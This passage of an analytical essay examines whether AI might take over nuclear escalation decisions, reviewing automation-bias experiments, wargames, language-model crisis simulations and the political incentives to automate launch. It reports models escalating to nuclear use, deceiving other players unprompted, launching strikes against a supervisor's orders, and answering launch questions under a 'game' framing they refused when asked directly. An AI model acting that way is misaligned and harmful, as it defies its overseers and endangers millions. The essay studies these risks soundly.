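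*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments in which people relied more on algorithms, relative to advice from other people, as tasks became harder. Horowitz and Kahn cite other research in which people trusted algorithms less as the stakes rose. A nuclear crisis is both very difficult and very high-stakes, so it is hard to say which tendency would dominate.

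### Experts facing AI in a crisis

Deciding whether to escalate involves much more than identifying an aircraft. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studies how AI affects military decision-making. According to the Cato Institute's summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, the use of AI by either side significantly affected the crisis decisions of American national security practitioners in survey experiments. If officials respond differently to an attack because a machine carried it out, the attacker has a reason to lie about whether a person gave the order.

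CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes wargames from early 2023 that seem to contradict this. Players with at least ten years' experience faced a nuclear-armed rival, and the researchers randomly varied how advanced the rival's AI was. This had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS varied the rival's general level of AI, while the survey experiments were about actions or information that came from AI. An official might care far more about an algorithm that had just sunk a ship than about a rival's research programme. Wargames also rarely have enough players to detect a modest effect, so CSIS's result doesn't rule one out.

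An AI adviser could also be more cautious than the people it advises. In a Taiwan Strait wargame described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human council threatened force and used offensive cyber operations, while the AI recommended a more defensive approach. If automation bias had led the council to defer to that AI, the council would have escalated less, so giving up control in practice does not always make war more likely.

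The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asked a group of experts to think through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which the American National Security Council had an AI adviser. Carnegie thought AI was unlikely to replace the council's traditional members, but that its effects might be greater if the United States knew its adversaries had similar technology. A president who believed Beijing's software could plan a response in seconds might feel less able to wait for a long meeting.

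### When is approval still a decision?

Control can pass to a machine without anybody formally delegating it, as it did with the Patriot crews in Iraq. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that even the most autonomous systems mostly work in teams with people, and that automation bias is the chief danger in those teams. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the sidestepping of human "firebreaks" among the ways AI might increase the risk of escalation.

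Suppose an enemy has sunk an American destroyer and the President has ten minutes to respond. Software has compared 40 possible responses and displays the three with the highest scores. All three are military strikes, because its designers programmed it to score each response by the damage it does to the enemy's forces, and waiting a day does none. The President chooses the smallest strike, but the designers' scoring rule had already made a strike of some kind much more likely.

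None of these experiments tested that situation. In the aircraft task, participants knew both possible answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the task could measure only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act because the machine gave no prompt. An option missing from a menu would cause the second kind of error. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on how people and machines work together under pressure. A useful version would give every team the same crisis and vary only which options the AI displayed.

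Schneider and colleagues' wargame suggests that people don't always keep to the options they are given. Teams chose from a list of sixteen actions but also described their plans in their own words. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit overconfidently planned to attack the enemy's nuclear command network, although they had learned that they had no access to it. However, these teams had time to argue, and a leader with only a few minutes might not consider options beyond those on the screen.

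Human staff also leave out options when they brief leaders, but a president can ask a general what is missing and hear an admiral disagree. To preserve some of that scrutiny, a human staff could write down its own options before seeing the software's. Participants in the aircraft experiment also had to give an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them more willing to reject it. If so, the experiment understates automation bias in systems that show the machine's answer first.

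In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on case studies that include Army and Navy air defences. They recommend reducing automation bias through training, design and better processes. In a crisis, some of these measures would take up time that the software was supposed to save.

A person who approves a machine's recommendation is still making a decision if they could have reached a different conclusion and acted on it. For that, they need some evidence that doesn't come from the same software, enough time to consider it, and the freedom to wait or choose an option the software didn't list. They also have to be able to refuse without ruining their career. Officers can blame the software if they follow it, but may take all the blame if they overrule it and turn out to be wrong.

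An officer who approves nearly every recommendation may still be exercising judgement. Suppose software recommends 100 strikes, five of them mistaken, and two officers each reject five. The first checks the evidence and rejects four of the mistaken strikes and one good one. The second rejects five at random to look careful, and has only about a one in four chance of catching any of the mistaken strikes. Their approval rates are the same, but only the first is exercising judgement. Armed forces could tell such officers apart by inserting known mistakes into the recommendations during exercises.

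They could test a president's advisers in the same way, but a president may never face the real decision, and would have little time if it came. In the earlier example of a submarine-launched missile, the leader had five minutes to decide. If checking the software's recommendation took eight minutes, the president would have to accept or reject it unchecked, based on how far he or she trusted the software. A president could judge how far to trust it more carefully in peacetime, after seeing how it had failed in exercises.

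## What do language models do when they make the escalation decisions?

Researchers can also run simulated crises in which language models control the countries instead of people. The stakes aren't real, but the models make the escalation decisions, so these simulations give some idea of what might happen if a state delegated those decisions to them.

### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of one language model in charge of eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences each day. The researchers repeated this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-4, which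 lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even in the peaceful scenario. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Their stated reasons included deterrence and the advantage of striking first. Still, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones.

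*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with players simulated by language models in a two-round game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

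The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion between the players or only state the team's decision. In the discussions, the simulated players barely responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not reproduce the differences among real people. A government that replaced its security council with a simulated one would therefore lose much of the disagreement that makes a council useful.

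### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed simulation so far is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. One power has more warheads and the other has a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

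A turn worked like this:

1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge such things.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an action and privately chose one, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.
4. Both chosen actions took effect at the same time. In general, the country that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

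The simulation also included accidents. Once a country did anything on the nuclear part of the scale, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing its action with one up to three steps higher. Only that country learned that the escalation was an accident.

The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. Each model has 14 games, because a game against a copy of itself counts twice.

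| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | None | 7% (one game) | 14% (two games, both through accidents) |

The first row may slightly overstate how often the models used tactical weapons. It covers every action ranked at or above a single tactical strike, including two that are only threats, one to destroy cities and the other a final warning. Payne mentions three occasions when a country made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

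Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but no model chose any of the eight concessions, not even a purely symbolic gesture of restraint. The most conciliatory action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices.

Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But the scoring could explain much of their reluctance to concede. A concession ranked below every hostile act, so it would usually lose a country territory, and territory decided who won. GPT-5.2's reasoning in one game described territory as "the only victory metric". A country got no credit for avoiding a nuclear war, and even the three games that ended in nuclear war had a winner. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the instructions said that backing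 down would cause a cascade of allies to defect.

A better test would give both countries a very low score after any nuclear exchange and a modest one after a compromise. If the models still never conceded, the cause would have to be the models themselves.

### What the "95%" counts

Most news coverage led with one figure, 95%. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, said that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. In the paper, Payne first gives 95% as the share of games in which both countries engaged in nuclear signalling, which need not involve firing a weapon. Much later, he gives the same figure for tactical use.

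The reported rates of tactical nuclear use, 95% and about 75%, can both be right. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* explains that at least one side used a tactical weapon in 20 of the 21 games. The model-by-model rates are consistent with this, and they mean that 32 of the 42 players used one. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75%, which matches that share of players. The one game without tactical use must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

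Neither figure is the chance that a model will choose a nuclear weapon in any one decision. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, Payne's charts show that even the most aggressive model took actions at this level on at most 11% of occasions. Games averaged nearly 16 turns and had two players, so an action that is uncommon on any one turn can still occur in almost every game.

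Two accounts also misreport how often opponents de-escalated after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), puts it at only 25%, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports something similar. In the paper itself, the 25% figure covers nuclear-level actions of every kind, including mere announcements. For actions at or above tactical use, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (four out of 28) in another.

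### Running out of time

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In nine of the 21 games, the players knew only that play would last at most 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. In a contest for mineral deposits, it used a tactical nuclear weapon when it was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning output included the statement that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

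This matters because a government that automates for speed expects its machine to decide under a deadline. If a defence ministry tested GPT-5.2 in long exercises with no time limit, it would see a cautious system that used a nuclear weapon one time in six, and might conclude that a little more training would fix the problem. It would then deploy the system under deadlines, where that caution had disappeared.

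The deadline may not be the whole cause, though, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, defeat would destroy the regime, and in another, whoever struck first would probably survive. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

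The deadline explanation is more plausible because Claude and Gemini escalated about as much on average with deadlines as without them, so the scenarios did not make every model more aggressive. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in early runs of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, though he gives no figures for them. Repeating each scenario with and without a time limit would settle the question.

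### Wars that started by accident

Three of the 21 games ended in full nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose that outcome in one game, on the fourth turn of the first-strike scenario. This choice more or less followed its instructions, under which success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent finished preparing.

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars by escalating the model's choices. In one, the model chose a final warning, and the rule moved it up one step. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as limited to military targets, and the rule moved it up three steps. The LessWrong post seems right that these cases are not evidence of whether GPT-5.2 would start a full nuclear war. The post also objects that accidents could only escalate and that Payne includes them in the models' totals, so some of the lower-level figures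 may be too high as well.

Still, GPT-5.2 had reached a point where one accident could start a full nuclear war. The risk of an accident grows with each nuclear-level action. If a country takes five such actions in a crisis and each has a 10% chance of going further than intended, the chance of at least one accident is 41%. In the tournament, 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident.

The models were prompted to consider telling an opponent when an escalation was accidental, but none ever did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. The scoring explains this silence less well than it explains the missing concessions, because territory depended on actions, not messages. The models might have predicted that their opponents would not believe them. If two real governments delegated both their weapons and their messages to such systems, one side could mistake a technical fault for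 an attack while the other side said nothing to correct it.

### Credible threats between machines

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility made conflicts escalate faster. This would be a serious problem for the commitment argument, which assumes that a threat works better when the other side believes it. His evidence comes from the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Players | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
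|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the Claude game fits the claim. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but never went beyond signalling. The two copies of Gemini did not trust each other, yet they reached the nuclear part of the scale first. The three games also used different scenarios, so even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret.

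The Claude game shows how a credible threat can fail to deter. Such a threat works only on an opponent that would rather give way than suffer the consequences. An opponent that never gives way learns from the threat only how far it must escalate to keep up.

However, the tournament did not test a commitment device, because a country could announce a nuclear response and then do something else, and its opponent saw the announcement only after both had acted. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than announced 70% of the time in the middle of the scale. A direct test would let one country install a visible response that it could not cancel, and then check whether the other country stopped escalating before the point that would trigger it.

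It is unclear whether the models' explicit threats worked. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of the 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", but Payne does not say how often they de-escalated on comparable turns without a threat. A rate of 15% would suggest that the threats worked fairly well, and a rate of 35% that they backfired.

### Asking the question differently

Two studies from August 2026 test whether models still choose nuclear weapons when researchers change the set-up. Jensen and colleagues, of the American think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Half of their 151 scenarios concern escalation. The researchers cast real nuclear-armed states as the decision-makers, shuffled the answer options and asked every question five times. Scale AI is not a neutral party, because it has worked on military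 decision systems for the American government, as Rivera and colleagues note.

Each of the eight models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models threatened nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got almost the opposite result with nine models, four of which launched nuclear weapons in over 80% of runs under every condition. The task was the last move of a board game in which only one country had nuclear weapons. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality, and they told the model that its leadership expected it to win, that a launch would win immediately and that there would be no retaliation.

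GPT-5.2 took part in all these tests.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended games | Crossed the tactical threshold in 1 of 6 |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Crossed it in 8 of 8 |
| Jensen and colleagues, single questions about a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, last move of a board game, in English | Launched in all 90 runs |

Some of this gap arises because one study counts games and the other counts answers. If a country had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each of 16 turns, it would use one in about 28% of games. That is above GPT-5.2's rate in open-ended games and far below its rate in games with deadlines. The rest of the gap must come from the set-up, including what the instructions reward and how the options are described. A claim like "GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons" therefore means little without a description of the test.

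Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can also affect how often a model launches. When Touchent asked in English about a country that was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53%. In Japanese, the rates were 0% and 13%. Adding an instruction to do all the reasoning in English raised Claude's rate from 40% to 93%, even though the question was already in English. A defence official who added that instruction so that auditors could read the reasoning would probably not expect it to affect launch decisions.

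Language models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because states have different doctrines, and some threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

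### Do the models treat it as a game?

A model that recognises it is in a game may play to win, and may behave differently in a real crisis. Touchent found some evidence that framing matters. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but they all answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

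This makes the high launch rates less informative about how models would respond to a plain request for a nuclear decision. But it is not very reassuring about delegation, because a ministry that wanted answers could use the same framing. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by telling their models that the consequences would be real and not mentioning a simulation. The models still escalated, but the countries were named after colours, so the models may have recognised that the scenario was simulated.

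Some of the escalation may come from the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats credible, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn from the threats but not from those private discussions. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check it against the training data.

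If they are right, a state could train its own model on different material, including its leaders' private deliberations. None of the studies tests a system like that, or one with the safeguards a military buyer might demand. Newer models may also behave differently. Payne expected the three models he tested to be out of date soon, and by August researchers were testing later versions of Claude and Gemini.

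Better reasoning alone may not make models safe to trust with these decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes 2025 simulations in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including some built for step-by-step reasoning. Models deceived others without being told to, and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not eliminate this behavior. A human override therefore has to work outside the model, for instance by physically cutting its connection to the weapons.

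There is also no good human comparison for the nuclear results. In the cyberattack wargame described earlier, 9% of the human teams used nuclear weapons in the more dangerous scenario. That is far below the rates in Payne's tournament, but the two games had different rules, lengths and ways of winning. The obvious experiment is to have experienced officials play Payne's game with the same scoring. If they also used tactical weapons in most games, the game would be the main cause of the models' nuclear use.

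### Would these results encourage a state to delegate?

The simulations are evidence about what delegation might lead to, but not about whether governments feel pressure to delegate or will do so, because no government chose to hand anything over. Payne writes in his summary that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", and he expects models to advise strategists and make combat decisions at lower levels.

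The results could still influence governments, probably toward caution, since a statistic can discourage delegation just as effectively when it is misunderstood. According to the LessWrong post, a member of the Committee on Foreign Affairs shared the coverage of Payne's study to promote related legislation.

A government looking for a commitment device would want a machine that never backs down, and Payne's models never conceded anything. But it would also want the machine to fire reliably when the enemy crosses the line and to hold fire reliably otherwise. A model that switches between nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question is bad at both. These results give such a government one more reason to prefer a crude trigger to a language model.

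A government that wants speed needs good judgement in very little time, but GPT-5.2 became most dangerous when time was short. The government could forbid the model to recommend nuclear use, but then the model could not order the fast retaliation that the government wanted it for.

The LessWrong post proposes a treaty that could let an independent AI system veto a human decision to escalate, without any power to start or escalate a conflict itself. This would avoid the worst results of the simulations, because a mistake by the system could block a strike but not launch one. However, it would weaken deterrence if an enemy thought the system might veto retaliation, so a nuclear-armed state would probably accept a veto only over a first strike.

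## Would political leaders give up the decision?

A machine can take over the decision to launch nuclear weapons only if a leader lets it. Peter W. Singer, the defence analyst who found the use of AI in the American "dead hand" proposal alarming, thinks no government is likely to allow this. In a June 2026 commentary for AI Frontiers, he gives unreliable software, the lack of training data and laws against automated launch as reasons. But he accepts that technology and laws may change, so his main argument is about politics, which he thinks will not change.

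### Leaders guard the decision

Singer argues that a president who would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice would never let one decide whether to start a nuclear war, because political leaders are very confident in their own judgement. The Cold War mostly supports him. American and Soviet officials had decades to hand launch decisions to computers, and a simple trigger would not have needed good AI, but they kept those decisions for people despite early military interest in AI. Geist and Lohn describe how early AI researchers won government money by promising military uses. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon predicted that work on computer chess would soon lead to machines that could make strategic decisions in simplified military operations, and by the mid-1950s the US Air Force was supporting the first working AI programs.

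Leaders did not always keep these decisions for themselves, though. The American presidents who secretly pre-delegated authority to senior commanders presumably valued their power as much as any leader does, but they also wanted to be sure that somebody could retaliate. They chose officers instead of a machine, which supports Singer's argument, but they still gave up sole control, which weakens it.

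Singer thinks autocrats are even less likely to give up the decision. He cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System", which he says allows only the chairman of the Central Military Commission to order a nuclear launch. The chairman is also the head of the Communist Party. But the rule doesn't limit how he gives the order. He could switch on an automated system without giving any other person power. The rule also makes decapitation more tempting, because an enemy may be able to prevent retaliation by killing one man.

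An autocrat who wants retaliation to follow his death has to rely on other people or a machine. If he gives launch authority to his generals, they could use it to bargain for power, or ignore his wishes once he is dead. Suppose sharing this authority adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a coup that kills him, while an automated system has a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of starting a war that kills him. If he cares only about his own survival, the machine is ten times safer, although its failure would kill millions of other people.

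An autocrat who automated retaliation because he distrusted his officers would still have to trust the programmers and technicians, any of whom might sabotage the system or add a hidden switch. He could also decide that uncertain retaliation is good enough and choose not to automate. So distrust of officers doesn't always lead to automation, but it weakens the claim that autocrats are the least likely to automate.

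*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that China's armed forces want AI decision support partly because they doubt their officers' ability to make decisions. This is some evidence that they see software as a substitute for good officers. The doubt concerns the officers' competence, not their loyalty, and it doesn't show that Chinese leaders would let software launch anything.

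### What voters would accept

Singer also argues that a democratic leader who even considered rebuilding the nuclear command system around AI would soon be out of office. He cites a poll in which only 3% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, found that 3% chose the most trusting answer when asked how often they could trust AI. Another 18% said most of the time, 49% some of the time and 27% hardly ever. The question was about information in general, not weapons.

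Other poll questions are more relevant. The same poll included a question about AI selecting military targets. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked 2,200 adults about weapons that decide by themselves to kill in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). YouGov asked in July 2026 about trusting AI with ethical decisions. The polling company Gallup asked about developing autonomous weapons in a survey covered by Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

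| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Should the military use AI to select targets? (Quinnipiac University) | 36% | 51% |
| Should AI weapons ever decide alone to take a life? (ARI) | 29% | 57% |
| Do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? (YouGov) | 11% | 73% |
| Should the United States develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? (Gallup) | 39% | 48% |
| Should it do so if other countries develop them first? (Gallup) | 53% | 32% |

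None of these questions mentions nuclear weapons, and opposition would probably be stronger if they did. So Singer is probably right that most Americans would dislike automated launch, even though his 3% figure is poor evidence for it. But Americans don't necessarily trust the president with the decision either. In a February poll by AP-NORC (2026), 27% trusted Donald Trump a great deal or quite a bit to make the right decisions about using nuclear weapons, and 59% trusted him only a little or not at all.

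Public opposition also depends on what rivals do. In Gallup's survey, support for autonomous weapons rose by 14 points when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. If Russia announced an automated launch system, American voters might become more tolerant of an American one at the same time as their government became more interested in it. A government could also reduce opposition by describing a launch system that stayed switched off until a crisis as research, or at least as a precaution. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49% of respondents supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while 21% favoured deployment.

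Voters can't punish a government for automation they don't know about. Public opinion is therefore a better safeguard against automation meant to add credibility, which a government has to announce, than against automation meant to add speed, which it can keep secret. In a country without free elections, public opinion is a weak safeguard against either.

Specialists also strongly favour human control. In the survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 96% of respondents said that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). So at least 7% wanted humans to make the decision but did not rule out autonomous AI control of the system that carries it out.

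Geist and Lohn suggested after their workshops that attitudes may change as younger people take over. Recent polls partly support this. YouGov found that 22% of adults under 30 trust AI to make ethical decisions, twice the share among all adults. But Quinnipiac found that people born between 1997 and 2008 opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, while those born between 1928 and 1945 supported it by 47% to 32%. Younger people seem to trust AI more in general but are more opposed to letting it select targets.

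The oldest people in that younger group will be only 43 in 2040, so most of the leaders in Geist and Lohn's forecast will come from the generations in between. In the same poll, 25% of people born between 1981 and 1996 and 21% of those born between 1965 and 1980 trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time. The national figure was 21%, which gives little reason to expect a big change in trust by 2040.

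### What the armed forces would gain

Armed forces adopt AI to save money, time or staff, or to improve at things they do badly. Singer argues that nuclear forces face little pressure to adopt it for these reasons, because their targets are mostly fixed.

Fixed target lists are a good reason to expect nuclear forces to buy less targeting software. They are a weaker reason to expect those forces not to automate launch, because an automated system would decide when to fire at targets that had already been chosen. A fixed list even makes automation easier. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system would only have to match an attack to a response that the President had already approved.

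Some nuclear targets, such as mobile launchers, also move. Geist and Lohn say the United States is interested in being able to track those of minor nuclear powers. American forces could use AI to do this without delegating any decisions, but the launchers' owners would then have more reason to automate their own retaliation.

Singer also seems to contradict himself about time. He says nuclear forces are not under pressure to save time, but later warns that hypersonic weapons could leave a leader less than ten minutes to decide. He treats this as a reason to expect bad human decisions, whereas Lowther and McGiffin use the same fear to argue for using a machine.

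As evidence about China, Singer says that none of its armed forces' more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals concerned nuclear decisions. Probasco and colleagues, who collected the requests from January 2023 to December 2024, don't discuss nuclear weapons, and Singer inferred from this that there were no such projects.

This inference is weak. All the documents were unclassified, and many were requests for small, quick projects from companies that had not worked with the armed forces before. Probasco and colleagues identified no requests for major weapons systems, read only part of the collection by hand, and did not count the requests by military task. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that China was working on automated nuclear decisions, and a 5% chance that such a project, if it existed, would appear in this collection. Finding nothing should lower the first estimate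 only to about 9.5%.

The collection does include requests for software that would forecast political tension and social unrest, help set military objectives, and help commanders plan their response to major international events. Such software could influence an escalation decision even if its designers never mention nuclear weapons. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying on it too heavily could make miscalculation more likely. They also warn that the United States may need new ways to send diplomatic and military signals if Chinese software is interpreting them.

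### Retaliation is a poor way to manage a crisis

Geist and Lohn's other explanation for Cold War restraint is that automatic retaliation did not solve the superpowers' hardest problems. Besides deterring an attack, a government may want to force an enemy to do something, which strategists call compellence, or to convince allies that it will defend them. It also has to reassure the enemy that it won't attack as long as the enemy behaves.

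Automatic retaliation is less useful for compelling an enemy to act than for deterring it, because getting an army to withdraw, for example, usually takes bargaining over when it leaves and what it gets in return. Automatic retaliation also makes reassurance harder, since an enemy that obeys every demand still has to worry that the machine will fire by mistake.

American promises to defend Western Europe were a good test of this argument, because Schelling's commitment device is supposed to make such doubtful threats believable. But Geist and Lohn explain that the United States chose to threaten retaliation in proportion to the attack, which gave its leaders more choices instead of fewer.

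Still, a leader who fears an attack meant to kill him may want the machine not to manage a crisis but only to ensure retaliation if he dies. Soviet leaders built most of an automated system for that purpose. Geist and Lohn recognise this as the one notable exception to their account, but it is a large one because only two superpowers faced the choice.

Leaders also make nuclear threats that strategists consider unwise. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the United States in the Taiwan Strait Crisis and Pakistan in the Kargil War. They think a government that is losing a conventional war might automate its threats as a gamble, because a leader who expects to lose power if defeated has little more to lose personally. They note that American intelligence agencies once estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed at as high as 50%.

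A leader in that position may not have time to build and test an automated system before the front collapses. He could bluff or adapt an existing system. Russia has one it could adapt, so it is more likely to take the gamble than a country that would have to start from nothing.

### Decisions that leaders never made themselves

Singer argues that no government is likely to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Most of his reasons would not support the broader claim, which he doesn't make, that governments will keep every escalation decision in human hands.

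Leaders guard the launch decision because automating it would take power from them. No president approves each shot from a destroyer's guns or each response to a network intrusion, so automating those decisions takes power from a captain or a technician instead. An autocrat may even welcome this. Singer writes that Chinese leaders want to steer military operations from Beijing, and they may prefer software that follows rules written there to officers who use their own judgement.

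Public opposition has not stopped the military from using AI in conventional war. Quinnipiac's poll found that 51% opposed AI target selection. It was conducted in the fourth week of the bombing of Iran, while American forces were using Maven to propose targets. Singer's argument about fixed targets supports the opposite conclusion in conventional war, because many conventional targets move. He cites a military analysis that called the cycle of hiding, finding and striking in Iran a "90-second war" lasting for months.

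The argument about crisis management applies to conventional and cyber war, since automatic counterattacks make bargaining harder there too. But a crew with a minute to stop an incoming missile will care more about surviving than about preserving the chance to negotiate.

Singer also doubts that a leader would follow an AI's advice against his own judgement. But if software had chosen which options to show him, it would already have shaped that judgement, much as advisers do when they prepare a president's shortlist for the Supreme Court. Singer himself says leaders under stress tend to fix on the first ideas that come up. He adds that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came from its frantic early days, and that officials later discarded them. If software supplied the first ideas and the President had only ten minutes to decide, he might not have time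 to discard them.

Keeping the decision with humans may not make war less likely. A RAND study co-author told the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI could give leaders "itchier trigger fingers" by making them think they would lose if they hesitated. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly predicts that AI will matter mainly by affecting how people think about escalation and risk. Singer also thinks AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war.

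### Which states are most exposed?

Even if most leaders refused to automate nuclear launch, one automated system could be enough to start a war, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. If each country had an independent 2% chance of automating launch over the next 20 years, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 17%. With a 5% chance each, it would be about 37%.

One country's system could push its rivals to build their own, so the choices would not be independent. Geist and Lohn point out that six countries had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and five of them saw the Soviet Union as their main enemy. Today China prepares for conflict with the United States, Russia and India, while India prepares for conflict with China and Pakistan. A Chinese system could therefore alarm three other nuclear powers.

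The temptation to let a machine decide is probably strongest for a dictator with a small arsenal, a much stronger enemy and generals he doesn't trust. He has reason to fear that an attack would destroy his weapons and kill him, no voters can remove him, and giving launch authority to officers might endanger him. North Korea is the closest match, although outsiders know little about how much its ruler trusts his commanders.

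Russia is at risk of automating the decision for different reasons. Its large arsenal and submarines should make it less worried about losing its ability to retaliate, but it already has Perimeter, so further automation might take less work than in other countries. It might also automate to deter NATO from intervening in a war against a neighbour. The risk would grow if a Russian leader were losing such a war and thought he would lose power if defeated.

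In China, one person controls launch, and the government is worried about American technology. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, China is on course to grow its arsenal from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If many of the new weapons could survive an attack, the temptation to let machines decide should weaken. The next few years may therefore be riskier than the 2030s, unless American tracking improves enough to cancel out the gain in survivability.

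Pakistan borders an enemy with stronger conventional forces, so it has reasons to fear a quick defeat and to make its threats more believable. But it makes nuclear decisions through a collective body, and a government that trusts its officers can pre-delegate authority to them rather than to machines. Britain, France and the United States are probably the least likely to give up the decision, because their submarines can wait before retaliating and their leaders answer to voters.

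The countries under the most pressure to automate nuclear launch may not have the best AI. A poor dictatorship could rely on a crude trigger, such as losing contact with the capital, and might do so in response to its enemy's AI. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that as AI speeds up conventional war, a weaker country may fear defeat within days and automate its nuclear forces before an attack can reach its leaders.

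## Do pledges and laws reduce the pressure?

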